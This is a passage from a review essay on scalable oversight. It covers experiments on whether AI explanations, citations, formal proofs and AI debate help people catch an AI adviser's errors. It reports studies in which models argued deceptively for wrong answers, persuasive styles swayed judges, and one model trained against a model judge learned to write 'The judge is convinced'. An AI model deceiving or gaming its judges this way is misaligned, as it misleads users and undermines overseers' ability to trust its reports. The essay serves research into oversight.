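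Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that always accepting its answer would not improve their accuracy. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it was an argument of a sentence or two. The researchers also wrote arguments for wrong options, in the same tone and at the same length as the arguments for right ones.

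The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People got 89% with the confidence score and 88% when they also saw highlights. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. Participants showed this pattern even though they learned the correct answer after every question, which most overseers never do.

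The book reviews were an exception, because there the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

Highlighted words say little about whether a review is positive, so it is perhaps unsurprising that they didn't help. A language model can write a paragraph of facts and reasons instead. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people 20 claims each to judge as true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT had written after reading the same passages. (Two more groups saw either arguments for both sides, or passages and an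 explanation together.)

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |

People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the passages. But because each claim was either true or false, an accuracy of 35% when ChatGPT was wrong means that people accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts. They spent about as long on these as on the correct ones, so they do not seem to have noticed the errors. Many said they found an explanation convincing because it quoted the passages, even where the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and just trusted the explanation.

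ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly, so someone who accepted every verdict without reading the explanation would have been more accurate than the people who read it. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people shown explanations would be more accurate on average than people shown passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time, even though explanations make people worse at catching its errors.

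ChatGPT was meant to give accurate answers, but in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) deliberately had an older model, GPT-3, argue for wrong answers. 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the label "true" or "false", and the other also saw a reason.

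A preprint of the same work, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), gives the size of the effects. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A reason added another 0.32 and 0.72 points. (The preprint also tested trivia, but it lists the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, when flight recorders are orange. The published version reports only the headlines.)

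Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This could happen even if deceptive explanations were no more persuasive. If people's first impressions are mostly right, honest explanations mostly agree with them and leave little room for their ratings to change, while deceptive explanations leave much more. The comparison between labels with and without reasons avoids this problem because both groups saw the same wrong verdicts.

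Participants did resist some bad explanations. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. For a false headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", GPT-3's explanation was that the organisation was planning a nationwide bus tour, which would not make the headline true even if the tour were real. Invalid explanations left belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, though the difference was not significant for true headlines. Readers can check validity by reading an explanation carefully, but they would have to look up whether the bus tour was real. A deceptive adviser therefore does better to argue validly from a false premise than to use a true premise that doesn't support the verdict.

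### Making checks cheaper or harder to skip

If people accept wrong advice because they do not think about it, one remedy is to make them think. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried this with decisions about food, using *cognitive forcing*, such as making people wait before the AI's explanation appears. As *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results, forcing made people accept fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones, and people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by user ratings would probably drop the forcing, just as it might drop "I'm not sure, but" from a chatbot's answers.

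Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice rather than a failure to think. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer or simply accept it, and weighs the effort of each against the consequences of a mistake. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so explanations gave people no new reason to verify the answer. For example, checking the argument for an answer to a reading question requires reading the passage.

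To vary the effort, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Across the five studies, which included 731 people, participants got no feedback on the mazes that counted.

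In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance. This may be because people can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can trace the path, while solving a large one takes far longer than tracing it.

Another study gave people the same path as written directions ("left, up, right, up"). The directions contain the same information as the highlights and sound equally sure, but they are much more tedious to follow. People accepted more wrong exits with the directions than with the highlights. This is the clearest evidence that the effort of checking matters in itself, since the content of the justification did not change. The directions did no better or worse than no explanation, which also counts against the idea that any explanation reassures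 people simply by being there, although a list of turns is not very persuasive anyway.

When the researchers coloured the part of the path beyond the wall blue, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

The mazes favoured explanations in that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, which anyone who traced the path would find. A language model's justification for a wrong answer may contain no such flaw, or may leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong. For a real system, making checks easier helps only if a wrong answer would fail them.

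*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on a more realistic task where people could also see the evidence. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with a language model's verdict and certainty score. Without leaving the screen, they could click to read two documents that the model had used. One group got no further explanation, another read an argument for the verdict, and a third read an account of what made the model more or less certain. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

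One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The model labeled this false, with the explanation that the claim distorts a quotation. In the original, a badly placed windmill might never produce that much energy, but a well-placed one could do so within three years. A reader who doubts this knows which sentence to look for in the documents.

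Explanations made people look at less of the evidence. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 57% of those who read an argument for the verdict and 55% of those who read about the model's certainty. But explanations did not significantly increase acceptance of wrong verdicts, which was 36% with no explanation, 39% with an argument and 32% with an account of the model's certainty. The explanations may have let people skip documents they did not need, or the study may have been too small to detect a modest harm, with about 70 people in each group and four wrong verdicts per person. Participants also had more reason to be suspicious than most users do, because half of the verdicts were wrong and choosing "more research" carried no penalty.

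People seem much more likely to check evidence when it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies, where the evidence was behind links to other websites, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, all but three participants opened at least one document.

### Verifiability

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the recommendation. Their standard is *complementary performance*, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

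Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science. Some problems may take impractically long to solve, but anyone with a proposed solution can check it quickly, as with a path through a maze. When people can check answers, even a poor adviser is useful. In one example, an AI labels images correctly only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people see whether each label is right. However sure the AI sounds, Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts its correct labels and works out the rest, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

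As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. By their count, the explanations let people check the AI's recommendation in only five, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanations mostly showed which features had influenced the AI. People and AI together did better than either alone in only three of these, and in those three they also did so without the explanations.

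The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations "allow verification" after the results were known. At least one entry is also questionable. They count a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, but Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had found no complementary performance in what appears to be the same experiment.

Si and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the thesis. People who saw both the Wikipedia passages and an explanation citing them had what they needed to verify most of the claims. They relied less on wrong explanations, but were no more accurate than people who saw only the passages, and that group was less accurate than ChatGPT. Fok and Weld could reply that reading ten passages is too much work to count as easy verification. That may be right, but if every failure is taken as evidence that checking was too hard, no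 experiment could refute the thesis. Researchers would have to measure separately how much work checking takes, for instance by timing people told to check, before seeing whether the explanation helped.

Fok and Weld concede that verification has limits. An illegal path shows that the AI's route is wrong, but not that the maze has no exit. To verify which of three exits is nearest, the judge needs the shortest path to each, not just a path to one. No explanation can verify in advance an answer that depends on chance, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The judge also has to know what a correct answer looks like. Fok and Weld conclude that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. If so, their thesis supports the argument's premise that judges often cannot check easily where oversight matters most.

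Researchers disagree more basically about whether an explanation must be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Fok and Weld think this matters little for a single decision, since a judge who can confirm the answer doesn't need to know where it came from. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment by Warren and colleagues, lists faithfulness as one of three separate qualities, along with plausibility (whether the explanation seems coherent and understandable to people) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goal). Sun warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence or hide how the model fails.

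Whether an explanation should be verifiable or faithful to how the system works depends on the decision a judge is making. To decide whether to accept a single answer, the judge needs something to test. Deciding whether to trust the system with future answers requires knowing how it works, and a verifiable but unfaithful explanation could mislead the judge about that. Plausibility doesn't help with either decision, although it is the quality raters can judge most quickly.

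### Sources that do not support the claim

A citation seems to be the ideal aid to checking because it shows the judge where to look, but it only serves that purpose if someone opens the source. It also persuades people who never open the source, because they take it as a sign of authority.

Biswas and Lin's *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) measured how often chatbots give users a source they can open. From 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the study kept the 368,644 in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. The chatbot's answer appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of these, but contained a web address in only 1.33%, a ratio of 24 to 1. In a small audit, the software that detected such appeals was right about two-thirds of the time, and adjusting for this lowers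 the ratio to about 16 to 1. The true gap may be smaller still, because the saved conversations do not always preserve links that users saw on screen.

Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. Appeals to authority did not seem to deter them. After Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic, answer length and other factors, users questioned answers with such appeals more often than answers without them. Chatbots may mention research mostly when the subject is contested, so this doesn't show that the appeals made people suspicious. The transcripts also don't record whether anybody clicked a link or searched elsewhere. They do include users asking the chatbot whether it is sure, which takes almost no effort, but the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake.

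Some bad sources are harder to expose than others. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Biswas and Lin mention, an American court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted cases that an AI system had invented. Anyone with a legal database could have discovered this in minutes, because a search for an invented case finds nothing. A real case that does not support the claim is harder to catch, because the person checking has to read it and understand what the court decided. An appeal to "recent research" is harder still to check, because there is no specific source to look up. If raters began to look up every source, training a model on their approval would discourage it from inventing sources, but it might instead cite real ones that do not quite support the claim.

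Whether a bad citation makes raters more likely to accept an answer depends on how often they open citations. As an invented example, suppose raters accept 60% of answers without a citation and 70% of answers with a citation they have not opened. If they open a share *q* of citations and reject every answer whose source does not support it, they accept 70% × (1 − *q*) of answers with bad citations. This falls below 60% once they open more than about one citation in seven. If they recognise an unsupportive source only half the time, and otherwise accept the answer at the usual 70%, they have to open more than about two in seven. The example suggests that fairly modest checking could remove the advantage of a bad citation, provided raters understand what they read. The click rates of 10% to 28% in earlier studies are close to these thresholds.

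People can also respond to signs of quality in the evidence itself. Warren and colleagues removed the source names from their documents and told participants to treat every document as reasonably reliable. Participants still tried to work out where the text came from, and some gave more credence to documents that contained statistics. A judge can therefore make the effort to open a source, feel reassured by the numbers in it, and accept the answer without really checking it.

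### A proof that need not persuade anybody

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

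The proof's 17 million lines of code are close to ideal for checking, though they would be hopeless as an attempt to persuade. An eloquent proof and a clumsy one have to pass the same test, and both fail if a step is missing. The proof also doesn't need to describe how Claude arrived at it, which illustrates Fok and Weld's point about faithfulness.

As with any formal proof, people still have to confirm that the final statement is the right one and that the proof relies only on standard assumptions. But a mathematician can do this by reading a tiny part of the proof.

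For readers who don't run the checker, the words "checked in Lean" work much like a citation. They have to take the certification on trust, and may not be able to tell whether the formal statement is the right one. A company could attach the same words to a file that proves something weaker, and most readers would be just as impressed. Readers have some protection because other people can rerun the check and have a reason to. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, did so in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), both for the original proof and for a later version of 76,000 lines. Other people can also check a citation, but few have a reason to open the sources in somebody else's chat.

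Few questions that people ask an AI adviser can be stated formally enough for a computer to check the answer. The patient who asks about malpractice needs to know whether the surgeon met the standard of care, and no program can settle that. But the patient may still be able to check parts of the answer. If the chatbot says the surgeon warned of nerve damage beforehand, it can point to the line in the consent form recording the warning, which the patient can read without medical or legal training. Four paragraphs on known complications, even if accurate, give the patient nothing comparable to look up.

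## Debate compared with one-sided advice when humans judge

A patient who asks a chatbot about malpractice hears only one side, while in a debate a second AI system might point out that the consent form never mentions nerve damage. In most experiments comparing the two formats, human judges have been more accurate after a debate than after hearing one advocate. The size of the improvement seems to depend on what evidence the debaters can show.

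### Debates about short stories

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for each answer to questions about a story and pick short passages from it as evidence. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with the whole story available. Workers who also saw the passages did better than those who had only the story, but adding the arguments did not help. On the questions whose wrong answer was tempting by both of the researchers' tests, about half of the total, accuracy was 68% with the story alone, 73% with the passages, and 72% with passages and arguments.

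*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debates in which each side gave an argument and then a counter-argument to the other side's. The 16 judges, chosen for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes to answer. They picked the right answer 72% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 75% of the time without either, but the difference was not significant.

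In both experiments, judges could search the story themselves. In the study that introduced consultancy, by Michael and colleagues, judges saw only the arguments and short quotes from the story that software had verified as accurate. The debaters were people, most of them from a university debating team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The comparison was not fully randomised, because the researchers began collecting debates months before consultancies and the participants changed over time.

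When GPT-4 played the advisers, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were 78% accurate in debates and 80% accurate in consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and judges chose the correct answer in 87% of its dishonest consultancies, compared with 60% of those by people. Adding an opponent may therefore help judges little when a lone adviser argues poorly for wrong answers.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that AI debate helped human judges more than one-sided advice did. Judges who could not see the story they were asked about were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after one-sided advice from an AI consultant, and 60% with no help. The researchers also made the debaters and consultants more persuasive, mainly by having a model write several versions of each argument and submitting the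 one that another model rated most convincing. When language models were the judges, verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. These trends may not hold for human judges.

### Supplying evidence and exposing errors

When judges cannot see the story, an opponent can help by showing them evidence that the other side would leave out, even if neither debater exposes a mistake. Suppose every story contains a passage that settles the question, and an adviser defending the right answer finds it 70% of the time. The judge answers correctly after seeing the passage and otherwise guesses between two answers. In a debate, somebody always defends the right answer, so the judge is right 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of the time. In a consultancy, where there is only one adviser, half of the advisers defend the right answer, so the judge is right 0.35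 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 67.5% of the time.

A more suspicious judge could close this gap by always rejecting consultants who produce no decisive passage. Such consultants have a 77% chance (0.5/0.65) of defending the wrong answer, and the judge would also be right 85% of the time. Real judges do not seem to be that suspicious, since dishonest human consultants won 40% of the time in the experiment by Michael and colleagues.

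Several results suggest that much of the benefit comes from evidence. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, passages helped but arguments did not. When Khan and colleagues varied what the advisers could submit, model judges did best with quotes alone, worse with quotes and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. Michael and colleagues read the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

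The amount of evidence cannot fully explain why judges did better with debates, since debates revealed an average of 3.5% of the story and consultancies 5.8%. Which passages the judge saw probably mattered more than how many. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent has had the chance to refute it and failed. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could reply.

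Verified quotes also limit how far a dishonest debater can mislead the judge. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not discover this. Their results are therefore most relevant to disputes about a record that both sides can quote, such as a contract or a log of a coding agent's actions.

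### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already have strong opinions, the COVID-19 pandemic, rather than a story the judges had not read. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. In each session, a judge first called the claim true or false, then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. All the advisers had reference sources to cite. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

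| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Judges overall were significantly more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The difference was also significant among judges with mainstream views, but not among sceptics. However, the benefit of debate did not differ significantly between the two groups in an analysis that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person, so these results do not show that debate helps people with mainstream views more.

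Judges' average accuracy changed little after consultancy because a large gain when the consultant was right offset a large loss when the consultant was wrong. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for judges who had first agreed or disagreed with the consultant. When these results are combined, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% with a consultant who was right and fell from 61% to 37% with one who was wrong, so judges accepted 63% of the wrong answers that consultants defended. About half of the judges who began with the right answer gave it up after a consultant argued against it.

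These rates also show how much debate's advantage depends on the coin toss that decides which answer a consultant defends. If the rates stayed the same, judges would do better with a consultant than with a debate whenever the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. At that accuracy, they would do just as well by accepting every answer without reading the argument. Debate is most useful when the judge has no good reason to trust a single consultant.

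Debate also made judges' confidence more informative. The Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy. But judges were overconfident in both formats, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

### Debates without a hidden text

In the most recent of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debaters had no private document to quote from. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as black holes and quantum computers. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one session, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

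In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that the ban held back an existing market. The false statement was that the government had paid for research into such flights, then lost interest because they were not viable. One debater cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other replied that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic airliner, so there was nothing to ban. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe without a verified quote from either.

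Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. Two other groups also read a debate and answered individually before discussing it. The table shows their answers before the discussion, with numbers of people calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
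|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, later discussed with two language models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The main debate group started with unusually low accuracy, which left more wrong answers to correct. Its final score of 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, and its nine-percentage-point gap from the consultancy group could easily be chance with groups of this size. Pooling the three debate groups gives a better estimate: accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 people switching from wrong to right answers and 25 from right to wrong. That imbalance would be very unlikely if debates changed people's minds at random. In the consultancy group, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the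 wrong one.

Debate probably helps people even without verified quotes, but by about ten percentage points rather than the sixteen in the main result. In the main group, accuracy rose from 20% to only 44% with debate among people who had started with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. That is still below the 50% expected from guessing. The formats also differed in that people questioned the consultant but only read the debates. No expert in the subjects had checked the statements.

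Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for example, a judge might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question asked before the debate and 58.4% on the different question asked after it, but the second figure was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues see a sign of transfer because the 58.4% is close to the main group's 57.6%. However, the true difference between the two groups could be anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the similarity is weak evidence.

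Judges' confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after consultancy, in which they heard one advocate, but their accuracy did not improve. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and was a better guide to accuracy. In a pooled analysis, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85, though only 28% of judgements were that confident. An organisation could act on the confident judgements and send the rest for further checks.

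### Judges who vote or confer

Several judges might do better than one, who is right only 59% of the time. Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had read debates, grouped them afterwards into 72 trios that had seen the same debate, and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people. The gain after the debate was only two groups, from 45 correct to 47, so it is weak evidence that confident judges' votes should count for more.

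Voting makes the benefit of debate look larger than it is for each person. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

This is higher than *p* when *p* is above one half and lower when *p* is below it. If a debate raises each judge's accuracy from 47% to 60%, the majority's accuracy rises from 45.5% to 64.8%, so a gain of 13 points becomes one of 19. The individuals in these groups did gain 13 points on average, and the majority vote gained 19. The votes therefore add little evidence about debate itself, but they do show an easy way to get more accurate decisions from judges who are right slightly more often than wrong. Majority voting would reduce accuracy on questions where most people stay wrong after the debate.

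Discussion did not have the same benefit. Groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who conferred with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change, and confidence also rose.

Panels made up entirely of language models produced a more worrying result. Carro and colleagues used copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing some to hold a true belief about the general subject and others a false one. The copies read the debate and then discussed it. In panels of three, judges who were alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those who were alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, outnumbered judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, and those with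 the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. When the researchers mixed different models and gave them different personal backgrounds, outnumbered judges with the wrong answer changed their minds more often than those with the right one.

Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but the evidence is thin. The difference within the panels of identical models was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the copies with false beliefs may just have followed their instructions more rigidly. None of the judges were human. The stronger finding is that models change their answers more often when they are outnumbered. In panels of three identical models, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% in the majority.

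### When the judge is a language model

Individual models also gained less from debate than people did. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 85% of the time before a debate and 79% after it, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72% to 48%. The small models strongly favoured whichever argument came first.

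Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so a debate could add little. This explanation fits the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where a model judge had no prior information about the story and debate raised its accuracy from 48% to 76%. It also fits the human results, since most participants knew little about the subjects.

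But models are not always worse judges than people. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, almost the same rate as the human judges. When Rahman and colleagues gave the GPT-4o judge and the debaters the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants, the judge's accuracy rose to 78.5%.

### Opponents who were not trained to win

None of these experiments made one debater's style more persuasive while holding the arguments fixed, so they test the opposition premise only indirectly. Judges still made mistakes after hearing both sides, from 12% of the time in the debates by Khan and colleagues to 41% in the pooled groups of Carro and colleagues. An opponent does not remove every source of error, but missing evidence and ignorance of the subject could explain many of these mistakes even if style had no effect.

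Michael and colleagues looked for style as a cause in about 24 debates that ended in a wrong verdict. They judged that rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge in two, and that the judge had relied on superficial behaviour in three. That is at most five debates, or 3% of the 154 they collected. The true share could be higher, because a judge won over by style may not realise it, and may look merely inattentive to someone reading the transcript. They attributed 38% of the mistakes in debates partly to inattention.

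The first experiment by Parrish and colleagues also provides a small sign that presentation matters. For every ten extra words in an argument, workers were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones. An opposing argument on the same screen did not cancel this advantage. However, longer arguments may have contained better points, and the workers never saw the two sides reply to each other.

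A larger limitation is that nobody had trained the AI debaters in these human studies to win. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues instructed ordinary models to argue for an assigned answer. Khan and colleagues picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts, which is a much weaker way to find winning tactics than training over thousands of debates. The models' developers had also trained them to be honest and helpful, which may have made them worse at defending false answers. In the COVID-19 sessions, the advisers relied mostly on conflicting evidence and hardly ever on stories or appeals to emotion. A debater trained on human verdicts would keep whatever tactics won, including deliberate manipulation if judges fell for it.

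Training could also make debate more effective. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compares trained debaters with "double consultancy", in which models trained to argue alone present the case for each answer. In one version, each side made a single speech, so the judge saw the same format either way. The judge was still more accurate with the models trained to debate, which suggests that having an opponent during training encouraged more useful arguments. The experiments with human judges do not test this possible benefit or the risk of manipulation.

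## Rhetorical style inside a debate

Liu and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of style by using 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave an opening statement of facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any. The 369 participants each read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose a side. They earned a 50-cent bonus if they picked the culprit.

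The researchers left four of the debates unaltered. In the other 64, they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four manipulations. They applied each manipulation equally often to the side with the right answer and the side with the wrong one.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Added another reason, with its own facts | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
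| Anchoring | Kept measuring later evidence against one point from the opening | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or technical terms | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Used bad reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

Together, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 72 to 76 people judged each kind of debate, so none of the four effects was significant alone, and there was no evidence that the effects differed in size. The longer arguments contained an extra reason, so length was not purely a matter of style.

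The manipulated side won 58.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the manipulations had no effect. Judges picked the culprit about 51% of the time overall, which implies they were right roughly 60% of the time when the manipulation was applied to the culprit's accuser and 43% when it was applied to the opponent.

Judges were also only 51% accurate in the plain debates, which suggests the evidence was hard to weigh. A small persuasive advantage changes more verdicts when judges are undecided. If the manipulations multiply the odds of winning by the same amount in every debate, as in the researchers' statistical model, they would raise a 50% chance of winning to 59%, but a liar's 10% chance to only 14%.

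### Manipulated debates compared with plain ones

The 8.6-point estimate comes from a model that assumes the manipulations help both speakers equally. The raw figures look less even.

| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker | Chose the second speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides plain | 72 | 70.8% | 29.2% |
| First speaker manipulated | 148 | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Second speaker manipulated | 149 | 49.7% | 50.3% |

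Second speakers won far more often with a manipulated argument than with a plain one, while first speakers won slightly less often. Because so few judges saw plain debates, the experiment can't rule out a gain of up to about nine points for first speakers, who also had less room to improve. The experiment gives good evidence that these manipulations can change a verdict, but weaker evidence that they help whichever speaker uses them.

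All the results come from four stories, and the main analysis did not account for differences between them. The results might differ for other mysteries or for questions outside detective fiction.

### An opponent who could not object

The experiment tests the opposition premise less directly than it first appears to. When the researchers rewrote one side, they kept the other side's turns exactly as they were in the plain debate. The opponent therefore never pointed out a fallacy or translated the jargon into ordinary words. If one debater called a witness's mistake about the time "a localized temporal inconsistency", the other could not reply that the witness had got the time wrong.

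The experiment shows that style can still sway judges who read both sides, but not how much of the effect would remain if the opponent could reply directly. A reply might help most against fallacies, which give the opponent a specific error to point out, and less against ambiguous language. UK AISI notes that in earlier human studies at OpenAI, malicious debaters could win by using such language.

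Only one side used a manipulation in each debate. If two copies of a model trained against each other, both would have a reason to adopt any style that won, and its effects might then cancel. The 8.6 points measure how much a debater gains by using the style against a plain opponent, not how much accuracy judges lose when both debaters use it. Judges could lose accuracy even if neither side had an advantage, for example because jargon from both sides makes the debate harder to follow.

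The researchers also screened the debates by having six language models judge each manipulated debate and its plain version. They kept the manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated it again. The result therefore probably overstates the effect of jargon or length that a debater happens to use. But training, too, selects for whatever wins debates, and does so through a much more extensive search. The screening also shows that arguments chosen for their effect on model judges can sway people.

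Liu and colleagues prompted the models to use these styles, so the experiment does not show that debaters would learn them in training. Training can produce other tricks, though. Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained with a model as judge and no opponent learned to write comments such as "The judge is convinced".

### Whether noticing the style helps

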